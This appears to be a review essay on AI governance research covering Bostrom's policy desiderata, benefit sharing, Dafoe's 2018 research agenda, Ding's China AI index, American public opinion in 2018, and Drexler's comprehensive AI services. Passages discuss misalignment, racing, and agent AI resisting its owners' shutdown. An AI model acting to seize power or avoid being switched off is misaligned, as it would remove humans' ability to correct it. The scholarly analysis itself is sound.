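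Endörfer's own theory would generally forbid an activity that is almost certain to kill someone if everyone else would lose much less by giving it up. People under the flight paths face largely independent risks, so someone will almost certainly be hit. A superintelligence might kill everyone or no one, and at a risk of 5% there would probably be no victim. Endörfer suggests that we may discount harms that will probably befall nobody. The theory could therefore make a 5% risk of killing everyone easier to justify than a near-certainty of killing one person, which seems backwards.

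Another part of Endörfer's argument applies better to AI. Some conduct is wrong even if the victims are fully compensated. For example, it is wrong to aim a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even if the shooter then pays for the damage. If payment made this permissible, people could pay to avoid consulting those they endanger. A developer who exposes the whole world to a risk of extinction without asking is open to the same complaint, however generous it intends to be later.

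It isn't obvious, though, how the developer could ask. Häggström points out that almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but that people without a veto haven't given informed consent in the medical sense. He concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the population as a whole. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw neither condition met in August 2025. American elections would also exclude people in other countries, such as the girl in Azerbaijan.

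Bostrom and colleagues discuss consent mainly as a norm that AI might undermine. They imagine a "super-persuader" that can talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Agreement would then be poor evidence that a deal was acceptable, and people might need their own AI adviser before their consent could count. This seems like a good reason to ask for people's consent before such systems exist. Sharing the gains with everyone makes the risk less unfair, but it doesn't adequately replace that consent.

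### Insurance between possible winners

People who don't care about fairness may still want to share the gains from superintelligence as long as they don't know who will get them. Bostrom and colleagues compare this situation to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Here some of the ignorance is real, because nobody can be sure who will build superintelligence, when or where.

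For most people, extra wealth matters less the more they already have. They would rather be sure of a moderate fortune than gamble on an enormous one, so they should welcome a scheme that works like insurance and redistributes some of the winner's gains.

An invented example shows how much countries could gain by agreeing to share the benefits. Two countries each have a wealth of 1. Whichever builds superintelligence first will have 100, and the other will stay at 1. Suppose the value of wealth to a country is the square root of the amount. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 to each, the same as a guaranteed wealth of about 30. If they agree in advance to split everything equally, each will have 50.5 for certain.

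Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, not even their own. They should therefore want rights that no winner can take away. International human rights law already supports this to some extent, although China hasn't ratified one of its two main covenants and the United States hasn't ratified the other.

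The obvious worry is that the veil will lift. In the example, each country has a minimum that it would accept instead of gambling, and whatever is left over is available for a bargain:

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 41 |
| 80% | 67 | 8 | 26 |
| 99% | 98 | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 | 0 |

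A favourite with an 80% chance of winning would refuse an equal split, but would still gain from a less equal one. The case for insurance therefore weakens gradually and disappears only when the winner is certain. As the favourite's chances improve, the terms get worse for the weaker country, so it should try to reach an agreement early.

The girl in Azerbaijan and most of the world's governments have no chance of winning, so they have nothing to bargain with at any stage. The insurance argument can justify sharing among the contenders, but sharing with everyone has to rest on fairness or generosity.

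By June 2025, it was clearer than in 2016 who might develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Bostrom could name the likely contenders in the United States, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though it was still unclear which of them, if any, would win. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), he proposed a way for outsiders to insure themselves. One or more companies would develop AGI under their host government's safety rules, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares. The host government would promise not to seize the companies or force out foreign owners. Investors who didn't know which company would win could buy some shares in each.

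People without savings can't buy this insurance. Bostrom estimates that world share ownership has a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. He argues that ownership of an American government project would be even more unequal. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they held equal stakes and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be about 0.96.

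This is a reasonable case against nationalisation, but the model still leaves most people with very little. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that taxes on the profits would spread the gains further. He says he is putting the model forward so that people can compare it with the alternatives, and without great conviction.

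### Continuity and whom it protects

Insurance is worthless if the insurer stops honouring its contracts when disaster strikes, so Bostrom and colleagues want enough continuity for institutions to keep working and for people to benefit from the deals they made beforehand. They also want to limit the concentration and permutation of wealth and power. Concentration makes the distribution more unequal, with one person, organisation or country owning everything in the extreme case. Permutation moves people to different places in the distribution, and at its most extreme a person's present wealth would not predict their future wealth.

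Advanced AI could both concentrate wealth and power and reshuffle who holds them. If machines replace workers, more income will go to the owners of capital, a smaller group. The first developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rapid change could also wipe out some investments and make others hugely valuable, and even a careful investor might not adjust in time. Bostrom and colleagues claim only that extreme reshuffling is more likely in a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that any of this is likely.

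One commenter on the reader's notes doubted that the law would have much influence, because someone who expects either an immortal life in utopia or the end of the world within five years has little reason to fear prison. If so, a promise to share the gains would depend on the winner's goodwill, or on an enforcer powerful enough to hold the winner to it.

Continuity is also where the vector field method is least convincing. If everyone drew someone else's name from an urn and took over that person's fortune, the rich would have much to lose and the poorest person almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues recognise the problem. They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons want less inequality, and would gain little from seeing a few of the poor swap places with the rich. This is a good answer to a social reformer, but it gives the poorest person no reason to want continuity,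 so that person would still prefer less of it.

Some of the paper's points about allocation would apply to any technological revolution, including the industrial one. The argument for continuity largely does, since factories and railways ruined some people and enriched others. The argument for universal benefit applies less well, because industrialization didn't expose everyone on Earth to a risk of sudden extinction.

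### What great wealth makes cheap

The remaining argument for sharing is about cost. Suppose a government cares a great deal about human consumers and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, it allows factory farming because this makes meat cheaper. As the country gets richer, the saving matters less, and the government will eventually discourage factory farming, which it would never do if it didn't care about animals at all.

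Foreign aid works in a similar way. A poor country can't do much for the rest of the world by giving away 0.1% of its income. But if a country became so rich that 0.1% could provide everyone on the planet with an excellent life, it would matter enormously that it gave 0.1% rather than nothing. Whether it gave 1% or 10% would matter much less.

Bostrom and colleagues call the desired property epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It applies to values that people can largely satisfy with limited resources and that few oppose except because of the cost. Examples include a basic income, relief for suffering animals, and artistic or community projects. In a very rich world, ensuring that generosity never falls to zero would do more good than raising its average level.

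The policy desiderata paper gives several reasons for sharing the benefits. Many people hold values that lose out today only because resources are scarce. A powerful actor that is unsure which moral views are correct could honor each plausible one with a trivial share of its resources. And anyone who thinks they ought to be even slightly charitable should want to ensure that the benefits are shared.

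To show what a basic income might require, they consider a payment of $40,000 a year to each of the world's 7.6 billion people:

$40,000 × 7.6 billion = $304 trillion

If this is to be 5% of the world economy, the whole economy has to be

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6.1 quadrillion

In 2017, the world economy was worth $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries. It would therefore have to grow by a factor of about 50 to 75, or roughly six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so six doublings at that pace would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that with human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month, in which case six doublings would take six years or six months.

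Five per cent is a lot for a transfer that is supposed to cost a "minute" share of resources. Bostrom and colleagues note that the ten richest Americans were giving away twice that proportion on average, but governments would have to agree on a transfer of this size every year. The cost would fall to 0.1% only if the economy reached $304 quadrillion, about 3,750 times its size in 2017. That would take nearly twelve doublings, or about 415 years at the old growth rate.

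The calculation also assumes that the number of recipients stays the same. Digital minds might be able to copy themselves very quickly, and if every copy were entitled to $40,000, six doublings of the population would cancel out six doublings of the economy. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this danger under their population heading. Wealthy countries now support children whose parents can't provide for them, but they couldn't if some parents could create children without limit. One solution would be to require anyone who creates a new mind to set aside enough money to support it, and a guaranteed minimum for everyone would probably need a rule like this.

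The philosopher John Symons doubts that the argument needs so much wealth. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as a philosophical fable, like the "state of nature" stories that early modern philosophers used to think about government. Ordinary economic growth also changes what rich countries owe poorer ones, so that question remains even if superintelligence never comes.

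Symons's point broadly fits the vector field method, since a duty that grows with wealth already applies to some extent at today's level. But the foreign aid example contrasts a poor country with an unimaginably rich one, and leaves out today's rich countries, which lie somewhere in between. Even in 2017, 0.1% of the world economy was $81 billion.

He also thinks parts of the chapter depend on unrealistically optimistic predictions that superintelligence is imminent. This criticism is weaker, because Bostrom and colleagues assume only that superintelligence could arrive this century, and they invite anyone who disagrees to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise.

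### A guaranteed minimum under a single ruler

Epsilon-magnanimity is compatible with extreme inequality of power. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues say it could come about if many actors with different values each had some influence over the future, or if one extremely powerful actor happened to be slightly generous. A dictator who spent 0.1% of the world's income on everyone else would satisfy the desideratum as well as a democracy would.

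Bostrom took the idea further in 2025. If one investor in a leading AI company ended up owning 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every person alive could have about ten solar systems. At least one investor in the leading companies is probably slightly generous, so it might seem unnecessary to worry about how widely people own shares.

He gave several reasons not to rely on this. The resources might turn out to be smaller than they look, or others might have a claim to them. People and governments that are generous now might behave differently after such a profound change. Many people also care about their position relative to others, and abundance alone will not satisfy someone who wants more than their neighbour has.

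A promise of future generosity might also seem too fanciful to reassure anyone, so that rivals would still take desperate measures to win a larger share. A reader who commented on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* bluntly rejected any model in which one company head or president gets the universe and everyone else has to hope for "some scraps".

Bostrom and colleagues give another reason for doubt in the original chapter, warning that automated security and surveillance could allow a regime to survive without the support of the public or of wider elites. Its members could then keep more of the country's output for themselves. Many past rulers had to share some of their wealth because they needed soldiers, workers and allies. A ruler who needed none of them could stop paying the guaranteed minimum at any time, and the recipients would have no way to prevent it.

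The insurance argument does better here because it supports rights that a winner can't revoke. The continuity desideratum also counts against concentrating power more than necessary. Neither requires political equality, so a population could be healthy, rich and secure in its private life and still have no say in how the world was run.

Some later proposals are meant to both limit power and share wealth. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a joint project with one run by the United States alone. A joint project would constrain any single country more, which would reduce the risk of someone using AI to set up a dictatorship. It would also be more likely to lead to a formal agreement on sharing the benefits.

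### Sharing before there is a superintelligence

By 2025 researchers were also discussing how to share the benefits of existing AI, which doesn't require an economy worth quadrillions. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warned that the way companies were developing AI could exclude billions of people from its benefits, especially outside rich countries. They argued that existing institutions had no systematic way to prevent this.

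Fairness is only one of the motives in this newer work. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025), also examined what a leading country might gain. They report that some analysts want the United States to widen access to its technology to strengthen its partnerships and hold market share against China. A country could also offer access only to governments that adopt common safety standards.

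These motives give powerful countries a reason to share now, which an appeal to fairness may not. Conditional access could also improve safety if it brought more governments into an effective agreement. But it is narrower than universal benefit, because if a government rejected the conditions, its whole population would lose access, including people who had no influence over the decision. Under the Risk Compensation Principle, those people would still be owed a share, because they would still be exposed to the risk.

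## The 2018 research agenda and the first studies of states, firms and publics

A list of desiderata sets a standard for good policy, but whether governments and companies would meet that standard, and how AI will change what they can do, are separate questions. Dafoe collected the open questions of this kind in his research agenda, which he drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018.

He defined the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI for the good of all. AI safety researchers work on how to build the technology, while governance researchers work on the people and organisations around it, who need the right incentives and enough time, training and support to build and use it well.

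To make the problem concrete, Dafoe imagines that a year from now the leaders of an AI laboratory conclude that they are close to a breakthrough. With a big push, they could probably have superhuman systems within 6 to 24 months in strategically important areas, perhaps hacking, lie detection, persuasion or AI research itself. The laboratory doesn't know which capability will come first, how several modest ones might combine or how hard it will be to make any of them safe. The question is what the laboratory should do and what governments should already have in place.

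This scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, since a system that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be enough to alarm a rival government. Dafoe therefore used "transformative AI" loosely, for anything that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, even if the change was smaller than the industrial revolution. He thought this would help researchers notice the small beginnings of larger changes, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

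Dafoe had helped to run a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within ten years, and about 25% within twenty. He warned against relying on these figures because nobody had checked whether the respondents were good at forecasting.

### Three groups of questions

Dafoe divides AI governance research into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance, and compares them to three jobs in planning a new city. The first is like knowing the price and strength of steel. The second is like understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might get in one another's way. The third is like drawing up a master plan that they could all accept.

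Work on the technical landscape is about what AI could do, when and in what order. Like Bostrom, Dafoe wanted to know whether progress might be sudden, but he listed several ways this could happen without a machine that improves itself. For example, progress might depend on three inputs and go only as far as the scarcest of them allows:

progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If Y and Z have reached 1 but X is still 0, progress is 0. When X rises to 1, progress jumps to 1, and the earlier work on Y and Z takes effect all at once.

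Forecasters would need early signs of such jumps. If E is an important event, such as AI becoming able to replace a large group of workers, a good sign Y should appear when E is near and not otherwise. Dafoe writes this as P(Y | E) ≈ 1 and P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1. He also wanted forecasters to practise on near-term events with a probability of around 50%, because they learn little from correctly predicting that something very unlikely won't happen.

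AI politics covers conflict and cooperation among firms, governments, researchers and the public, including the conditions for agreement between states. Dafoe thought international security was potentially the most important part of AI politics.

Ideal governance concerns what people would want to build if they could cooperate well enough. Dafoe saw a tension between security, which might require close surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down, and autonomy, which includes personal freedom and national sovereignty. He also wanted a simple, attractive picture of the benefits of cooperation, so that countries would stop arguing over who gained more.

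Dafoe called this cluster the least developed, both in the agenda and among the people working on AI governance. It takes up four pages, compared with 19 on the technical landscape and 14 on politics. He doesn't directly explain why, but one likely reason is that although political scientists had long studied constitutions and voting rules, hardly any had applied their work to AI. He advised recruiting them instead of trying to reinvent good government. The subject is also harder to start on, because a plan for governing AI depends on what the technology can do, what powerful actors will accept and what humanity wants.

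The cluster's purpose was still changing. The abstract of Dafoe's January 2018 talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), called it simply "AI governance" and described it as the question of what options were available. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) added a fourth heading, "policy", for turning long-term goals into practical near-term steps, and gave the Windfall Clause as an example.

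### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe, and misaligned AI is only one of them. The first he lists is robust totalitarianism. A government could combine lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors to make itself almost impossible to overthrow. Democracies would be at risk too, as power moved from the public to elites and especially to leaders.

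In this case the AI does exactly what its owner wants, so people who worry only about whether AI will obey will miss the danger. Better techniques for controlling AI could make this outcome more likely, because a dictator would have little use for a surveillance system that didn't follow orders.

War between great powers is another source of risk. A country might attack because AI has given it a large advantage in striking first, or because it expects a rival to become much stronger soon. AI could also make a crisis too fast and confusing for humans to manage, leading to a war that no one chose.

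*Superintelligence* centres on the danger of misalignment, in which superhuman systems have goals that don't fully match human values. Dafoe thought a race between laboratories or countries would make misalignment much more likely.

Competition could slowly erode values even in a world that avoided all of this. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what will keep it powerful. In an invented example, two countries start equally rich. One puts everything it can into growth and grows by 5% a year, while the other gives its citizens more leisure and grows by 4%. After a century the first economy is 2.6 times as large as the second, and after five centuries about 120 times as large. The second country can keep its leisure only if its rival leaves it alone. If it gives up leisure to keep pace, neither country has what its people wanted.

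Dafoe treats all four as externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He suggests that good institutions are plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with them, and that without such institutions it might take a "technical miracle" to get through safely. The claim about sufficiency seems too strong for misalignment, because institutions can give researchers money and time but can't guarantee a solution. They would be sufficient only if they could also stop everyone from building the dangerous system until someone found a solution.

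### What safety costs

How hard AI is to govern depends a great deal on how much it takes to make it safe. Dafoe describes this with a "safety production function", borrowing a term economists use for the relation between inputs such as labour and the output they produce. Here the output is safety, and the inputs include money, computing power, talent and time for evaluation, along with limits on what the system can do and norms that encourage people to report risks.

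He sorted existing opinions by how much safety would cost compared with developing the system itself:

| View | Cost of safety | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% of development cost | A modest effort reliably prevents catastrophe |
| Medium | 10–100% | The outcome depends on developers' incentives |
| Hard or nearly impossible | More than 100%, perhaps far more | It is like landing on the moon without ever having done a test launch |

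He added "we don't know" as a view of its own.

Suppose a system takes two years to develop, and making it safe requires only extra time at the end. If the safety work adds 5% to the development time, it takes about five weeks. At 50% it takes a year, and at 150% it takes three years. A laboratory with a six-month lead can add up to 25% and still finish first. Above that, somebody has to persuade or force its rivals to wait.

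People who hold the medium view disagree about incentives. Some think companies will take enough care because, like bridge builders, they don't want what they build to fail. Others expect companies to learn after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation, or expect humanity to muddle through as it has with nuclear weapons. Dafoe notes that learning from accidents works only if recoverable accidents come before irrecoverable ones.

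The pessimists expect profit, power and overconfidence to outweigh concern for safety. Dafoe thought they were most likely to be right if reckless development gave no warning and a moderate amount of extra work made a very large difference to safety. In that case, two more years of work on the finished system might decide the outcome.

Safety also depends on how much a slight advantage is worth. If a small improvement in performance earns only a little more money, developers can give up some performance for safety without losing much. But if the best system captures a whole market or decides a war, they will be tempted to skip even easy precautions.

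Dafoe also asked whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If so, outsiders might be able to check what a system was for without learning how it worked, which would make it easier for rivals to accept inspections.

### Surveillance, soldiers and advisers

The domestic part of the agenda explains how a country might slide towards totalitarianism. Dafoe thought that whether a government is liberal and democratic depends partly on who controls wealth and partly on technologies for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action.

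Search queries, emails, location data and face recognition may soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions and friendships without anyone having to follow them. This mainly helps whoever can use the information, often the state. But surveillance could also help countries verify agreements on AI, and it doesn't have to destroy privacy. Dafoe mentions cryptographic methods that let a computer search encrypted data for evidence of a crime while nobody reads the data.

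Dictators have relied on officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons could remove this check on their power. A government with good maps of social networks and effective automated persuasion might also break up an opposition movement before it had to use force.

Citizens could gain from AI too. A personal AI adviser could help people take part in politics with little effort, and other systems could help them find allies. An American who prefers a third-party candidate usually has good reason not to vote for one, because the candidate will lose. With better coordination, that person could promise to vote for the candidate if 40% of the electorate promised the same.

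Dafoe worried that surveillance tools would arrive before good AI political advisers. He guessed that the advisers would need something close to general intelligence, whereas narrower systems might be enough for surveillance. Chatbots that can explain a policy to a voter have arrived sooner than he guessed. The imbalance of power remains, though, because an adviser can tell people how to organise but can't protect them from the police.

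### Oligopoly and tax competition

AI also affects who controls wealth. A digital product costs a lot to develop and very little to copy, so the best one can serve almost everybody. Dafoe pointed to Google in search, Facebook in social networking and Amazon in online shopping, and thought a few firms might capture most of the value of AI services worldwide.

Automation already showed some signs of affecting politics. Dafoe cites Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda, who found in survey data from 17 European countries that people whose jobs were easier to automate were more supportive of redistribution. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found more support for nationalist and radical-right parties among Europeans more exposed to automation. People with the same economic grievance may therefore vote for quite different policies.

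Some governments were already trying to build up their own AI firms. China had kept out Google and Facebook, which made room for domestic companies, and Canada was spending public money on AI research. Dafoe wondered whether countries like Canada could keep the benefits of such spending or whether their best researchers would end up in Silicon Valley.

A government that wants to share the gains has to tax them, which may be difficult if firms can move. Suppose a company makes $100 billion in profit and two countries each tax profits at 30%. The country without the company can cut its rate to 25%, attract the company and collect $25 billion instead of nothing. The other country then has a reason to offer 20%. Dafoe asked whether governments could agree on a global tax system to prevent this race to the bottom, or whether AI firms were too tied to particular places to leave.

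The answer matters for universal benefit, because a basic income needs a government that can collect the money. He thought these economic questions mattered most if AI developed slowly, and that security would probably dominate once AI brought a strategic military advantage.

### An index of China's AI capacity

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some people concluded that China was already winning an AI arms race. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report for the Oxford group, tested this belief with an index of national capacity.

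Ding identified four drivers of AI development and found one or more measures for each. He calculated each country's share of the world total on every measure, averaged the shares within each driver, and then averaged the four results with equal weight. A country with complete control of AI would score 100.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
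| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; investment in 2012–2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Overall index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China therefore had about half the capacity of the United States and was ahead only in data. Qi Lu, a senior executive at the Chinese company Baidu, believed that data would matter most in the end. Ding used the index to see how much more it would have to matter. If data has weight w and the other drivers have a weight of 1 each, the two countries are level when

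48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w

which gives w ≈ 5.2. Ding puts it more cautiously, as "over four times" the importance of each of the other drivers.

He called the index a first cut, and some of its measures are crude. The American figure for mobile phone users is 416.7 million, which is more than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions, not people. The result also depends on the year. China received 6.6% of the world's investment in AI companies between 2012 and 2016, but 48% of the funding for AI start-ups in 2017. If the commercial driver used only the 2017 figure, China would score about 23 and the United States about 32, a much smaller American lead.

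The rest of the report is probably more useful for governance than the index. Ding found that ministries were fighting over who controlled AI policy, and that local governments, companies and laboratories were pursuing their own interests rather than following a single plan from the top. An outside government that wants an agreement with China may therefore find both supporters and opponents there. At a seminar in November 2017, for instance, one law dean argued for embracing AI without worrying too much, while another speaker wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems in advance.

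Ding also described early versions of the surveillance that worried Dafoe. China's national plan called AI "irreplaceable" for maintaining social stability. The Ministry of Public Security was reportedly building the world's largest facial recognition database and testing extensive surveillance in Xinjiang. China also took some steps to protect personal data, including a demanding new national standard in January 2018.

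### What Americans thought in 2018

Dafoe's agenda warns that a shock to public opinion could push governments into an AI race that their own experts didn't want, as happened with technology policy after Sputnik. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried and failed to persuade the public that the launch wasn't very important. Within months, public alarm had changed American technology policy and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA.

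In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tried to find out what the public thought before any such shock. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them between 6 and 14 June 2018 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Respondents read a short definition of AI and five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list of 14.

More respondents supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), while 28% were neutral and 10% didn't know. Support was much higher among college graduates (57%) than among people with a high school education or less (29%), and higher among men (47%) than women (35%).

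People agreed much more about the need for care. 82% thought that AI, robots or both required careful management, and only 6% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both, and this made no significant difference to the answers. But people who were keen on AI and people who worried about it could both support "careful management", so the figure is weak evidence of which rules people wanted.

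Respondents were also unsure who should manage AI. They rated some institutions on whether they would develop AI in the public interest and others on whether they would manage it well. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers as developers, 49% in the US military and 44% in technology companies. Facebook did worst, with more than four in ten expressing no confidence in it at all. As managers of AI, technology companies had the confidence of 41% and the federal government only 26%, which complicates the case for having the government regulate those companies.

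Respondents held roughly the view of China that Ding had tried to correct. 46% rated American AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 52% gave Chinese research one of those ratings. Zhang and Dafoe then had some respondents read a short news item about an AI arms race between the two countries. The version about the risks slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI, while the versions with a nationalist message or an appeal to common humanity made no clear difference. Many people wanted both to invest more and to cooperate with China, and did not see these aims as contradictory.

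Zhang and Dafoe asked separately about machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. Support fell to 31%, with 27% opposed. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. Of all respondents, 26% expected the machines to be good for humanity and 34% expected them to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option described as possible human extinction.

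Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues later repeated the statement about careful management in *Preliminary Survey Results*, a survey of more than 13,000 people in eleven countries. They found that 91% of Europeans and Americans thought AI required careful management, and that agreement in the United States had risen 8% since 2018.

### Priorities, origins and present harms

The agenda is little help to someone deciding what to work on first. It runs from the price of computing power to the design of a world constitution, and Dafoe admitted in the preface that it can feel like a "firehose". He deliberately didn't rank the topics. He thought he could advise a particular person, but that researchers as a group should spread out according to their skills and interests. He suggested looking for questions that are important, tractable and neglected, or starting with whichever ideas appeal most.

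This is sensible advice for a large field, but if a group as small as the one at Oxford follows its interests, important subjects may have nobody working on them. The four pages on ideal governance suggest that this was already happening.

The agenda also came from a narrow circle. Dafoe thanks Bostrom, several other colleagues at Oxford and researchers at leading AI laboratories, and his annual report for 2018 describes a network of affiliates from the United States and Europe. The wider field was narrow too. Ding counted more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on beneficial AI, only one of whom worked at a Chinese institution. This narrowness matters most for ideal governance, which is supposed to identify values that all of humanity shares.

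Dafoe partly recognised the problem. He wrote that proposals had to make sense to people from different backgrounds, and he invited experts to fill the gaps in his knowledge. Ding translated Chinese writing on AI policy in a weekly newsletter, and Zhang and Dafoe planned surveys in China and elsewhere. These are good ways to learn what other people think, but they give those people no part in choosing the questions. Even the later survey by Dreksler and colleagues reported its main result only for Europe and the United States.

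A more common complaint about work on extreme risks is that it distracts from the harm AI already does. Dafoe replied that he focused on extreme risks because markets are less likely to deal with them, they often require early preparation, and he was writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes. He said he wasn't claiming that these risks were probable, or even the most important. He also thought that many present problems were milder versions of future ones, so solving them now would set useful precedents. His 2019 slides list privacy, fairness and accountability beside military and economic dangers.

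In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 25% of women supported developing machines that could outperform people at most work, compared with 39% of men. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. Women were, if anything, more wary than men, which is evidence against some critics' claim that worrying about superhuman AI is a luxury for men whom biased algorithms don't hurt.

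That answers the claim about who worries, but not the one about priorities. The same respondents ranked surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and data privacy highest among 13 problems that AI might cause. They rated a failure of critical AI systems that killed at least a tenth of humanity as less likely and, perhaps for that reason, somewhat less important to manage.

The two sets of priorities overlap on surveillance, which already violates people's privacy and could help keep a dictator in power. They overlap much less on discrimination. The agenda mentions that Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, but only to illustrate a kind of engineering fix that wouldn't work for more advanced systems. Software that treats job applicants or criminal defendants unfairly doesn't obviously lead to one of Dafoe's four catastrophes, so a researcher who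 followed the agenda would have little reason to study it.

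## From one agent to many systems

Three of the four catastrophes in Dafoe's agenda, all but misalignment, could happen even if every AI obeyed its owners. Around the same time, his FHI colleague Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was questioning whether advanced AI would take the form of a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that AI could become superhuman at practically every task without anyone building a superintelligent agent. He wrote the report as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to debates among AI safety researchers.

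### Superhuman services

Drexler starts from the services people want AI to provide. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. Most services have limits. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. Translating very well might require extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and the system might far outperform any human translator. But acquiring money or stopping its owners from switching it off would not help it translate the text.

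This follows from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows even a very intelligent system to have a goal that ends when a task is complete. A system has reason to gather resources and remove threats mainly when its goals are open-ended and concern the distant future. Drexler adds that human organisations have such goals, so they may pursue wealth and power using AI services that don't have these goals themselves. His report therefore makes AI behaviour look more manageable and leaves the behaviour of its owners as the harder problem.

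Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, so a collection of limited services can be generally intelligent if some of them develop new services. Human beings learn and act with the same brain, but software developers can separate the two by training a system, testing it and then releasing a fixed version. If a client needs something that no existing system can do, other systems design, train and test a new one. Drexler calls the end point of this process comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a set of services that covers nearly every task, including the creation of more services.

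The same idea gives Drexler a different route to very rapid progress. AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that people still do in AI research, and each automated step makes the next one quicker. In 2017 programs were already finding better designs and training methods for neural networks, although people still had to define what the programs should search through. In Bostrom's account a single system improves itself, whereas in Drexler's the improvement comes from a research effort made up of people and many separate tools.

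Keeping the parts separate should also help with safety, because developers can test each part, restrict the information it gets and use one system to look for flaws in another's proposals. Drexler thought people could let basic research move very fast and concentrate their oversight on applications, because a better training algorithm has no effect on the world by itself. He offered the model both as a description of how engineers already worked and as advice to continue.

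### Why people build agents anyway

The main objection, which Gwern Branwen makes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that agents will outperform collections of tools, so somebody will build agents. A tool in this sense gives advice and leaves the action to a person, while an agent acts on its own.

One of Branwen's arguments is that firms in fast markets will want to remove people from decisions because people are slow. Suppose a program takes ten seconds to work out a decision and a person takes ten seconds to approve it. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the whole process still takes 10.1 seconds, and the person accounts for 99% of it. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 the humans' mistakes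 increasingly decided games.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem should learn more efficiently than one that can't. Since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

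Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, put a related dilemma to Drexler after several conversations with him. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. To write a critique of Drexler's report, for instance, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of it in mind, and it is hard to see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. A system that learns its own internal structure will probably do better than one whose parts and connections are chosen by people.

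Drexler's reply depends partly on how he defines comprehensive services. They include agents that carry out limited tasks and services that coordinate all the others, so a general agent could do nothing that the services couldn't. This doesn't fully answer Ngo, who doubts how well the combination would compete.

Drexler has a better answer on speed. He expects machines to take over tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and high-frequency trading, where a delay can mean defeat. Strategy usually leaves more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer people a list of excellent options. People can also choose a strategy slowly and still respond quickly. The United States, for example, has spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that allows for retaliation within minutes. Drexler also doubts that senior leaders would willingly give up their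 authority.

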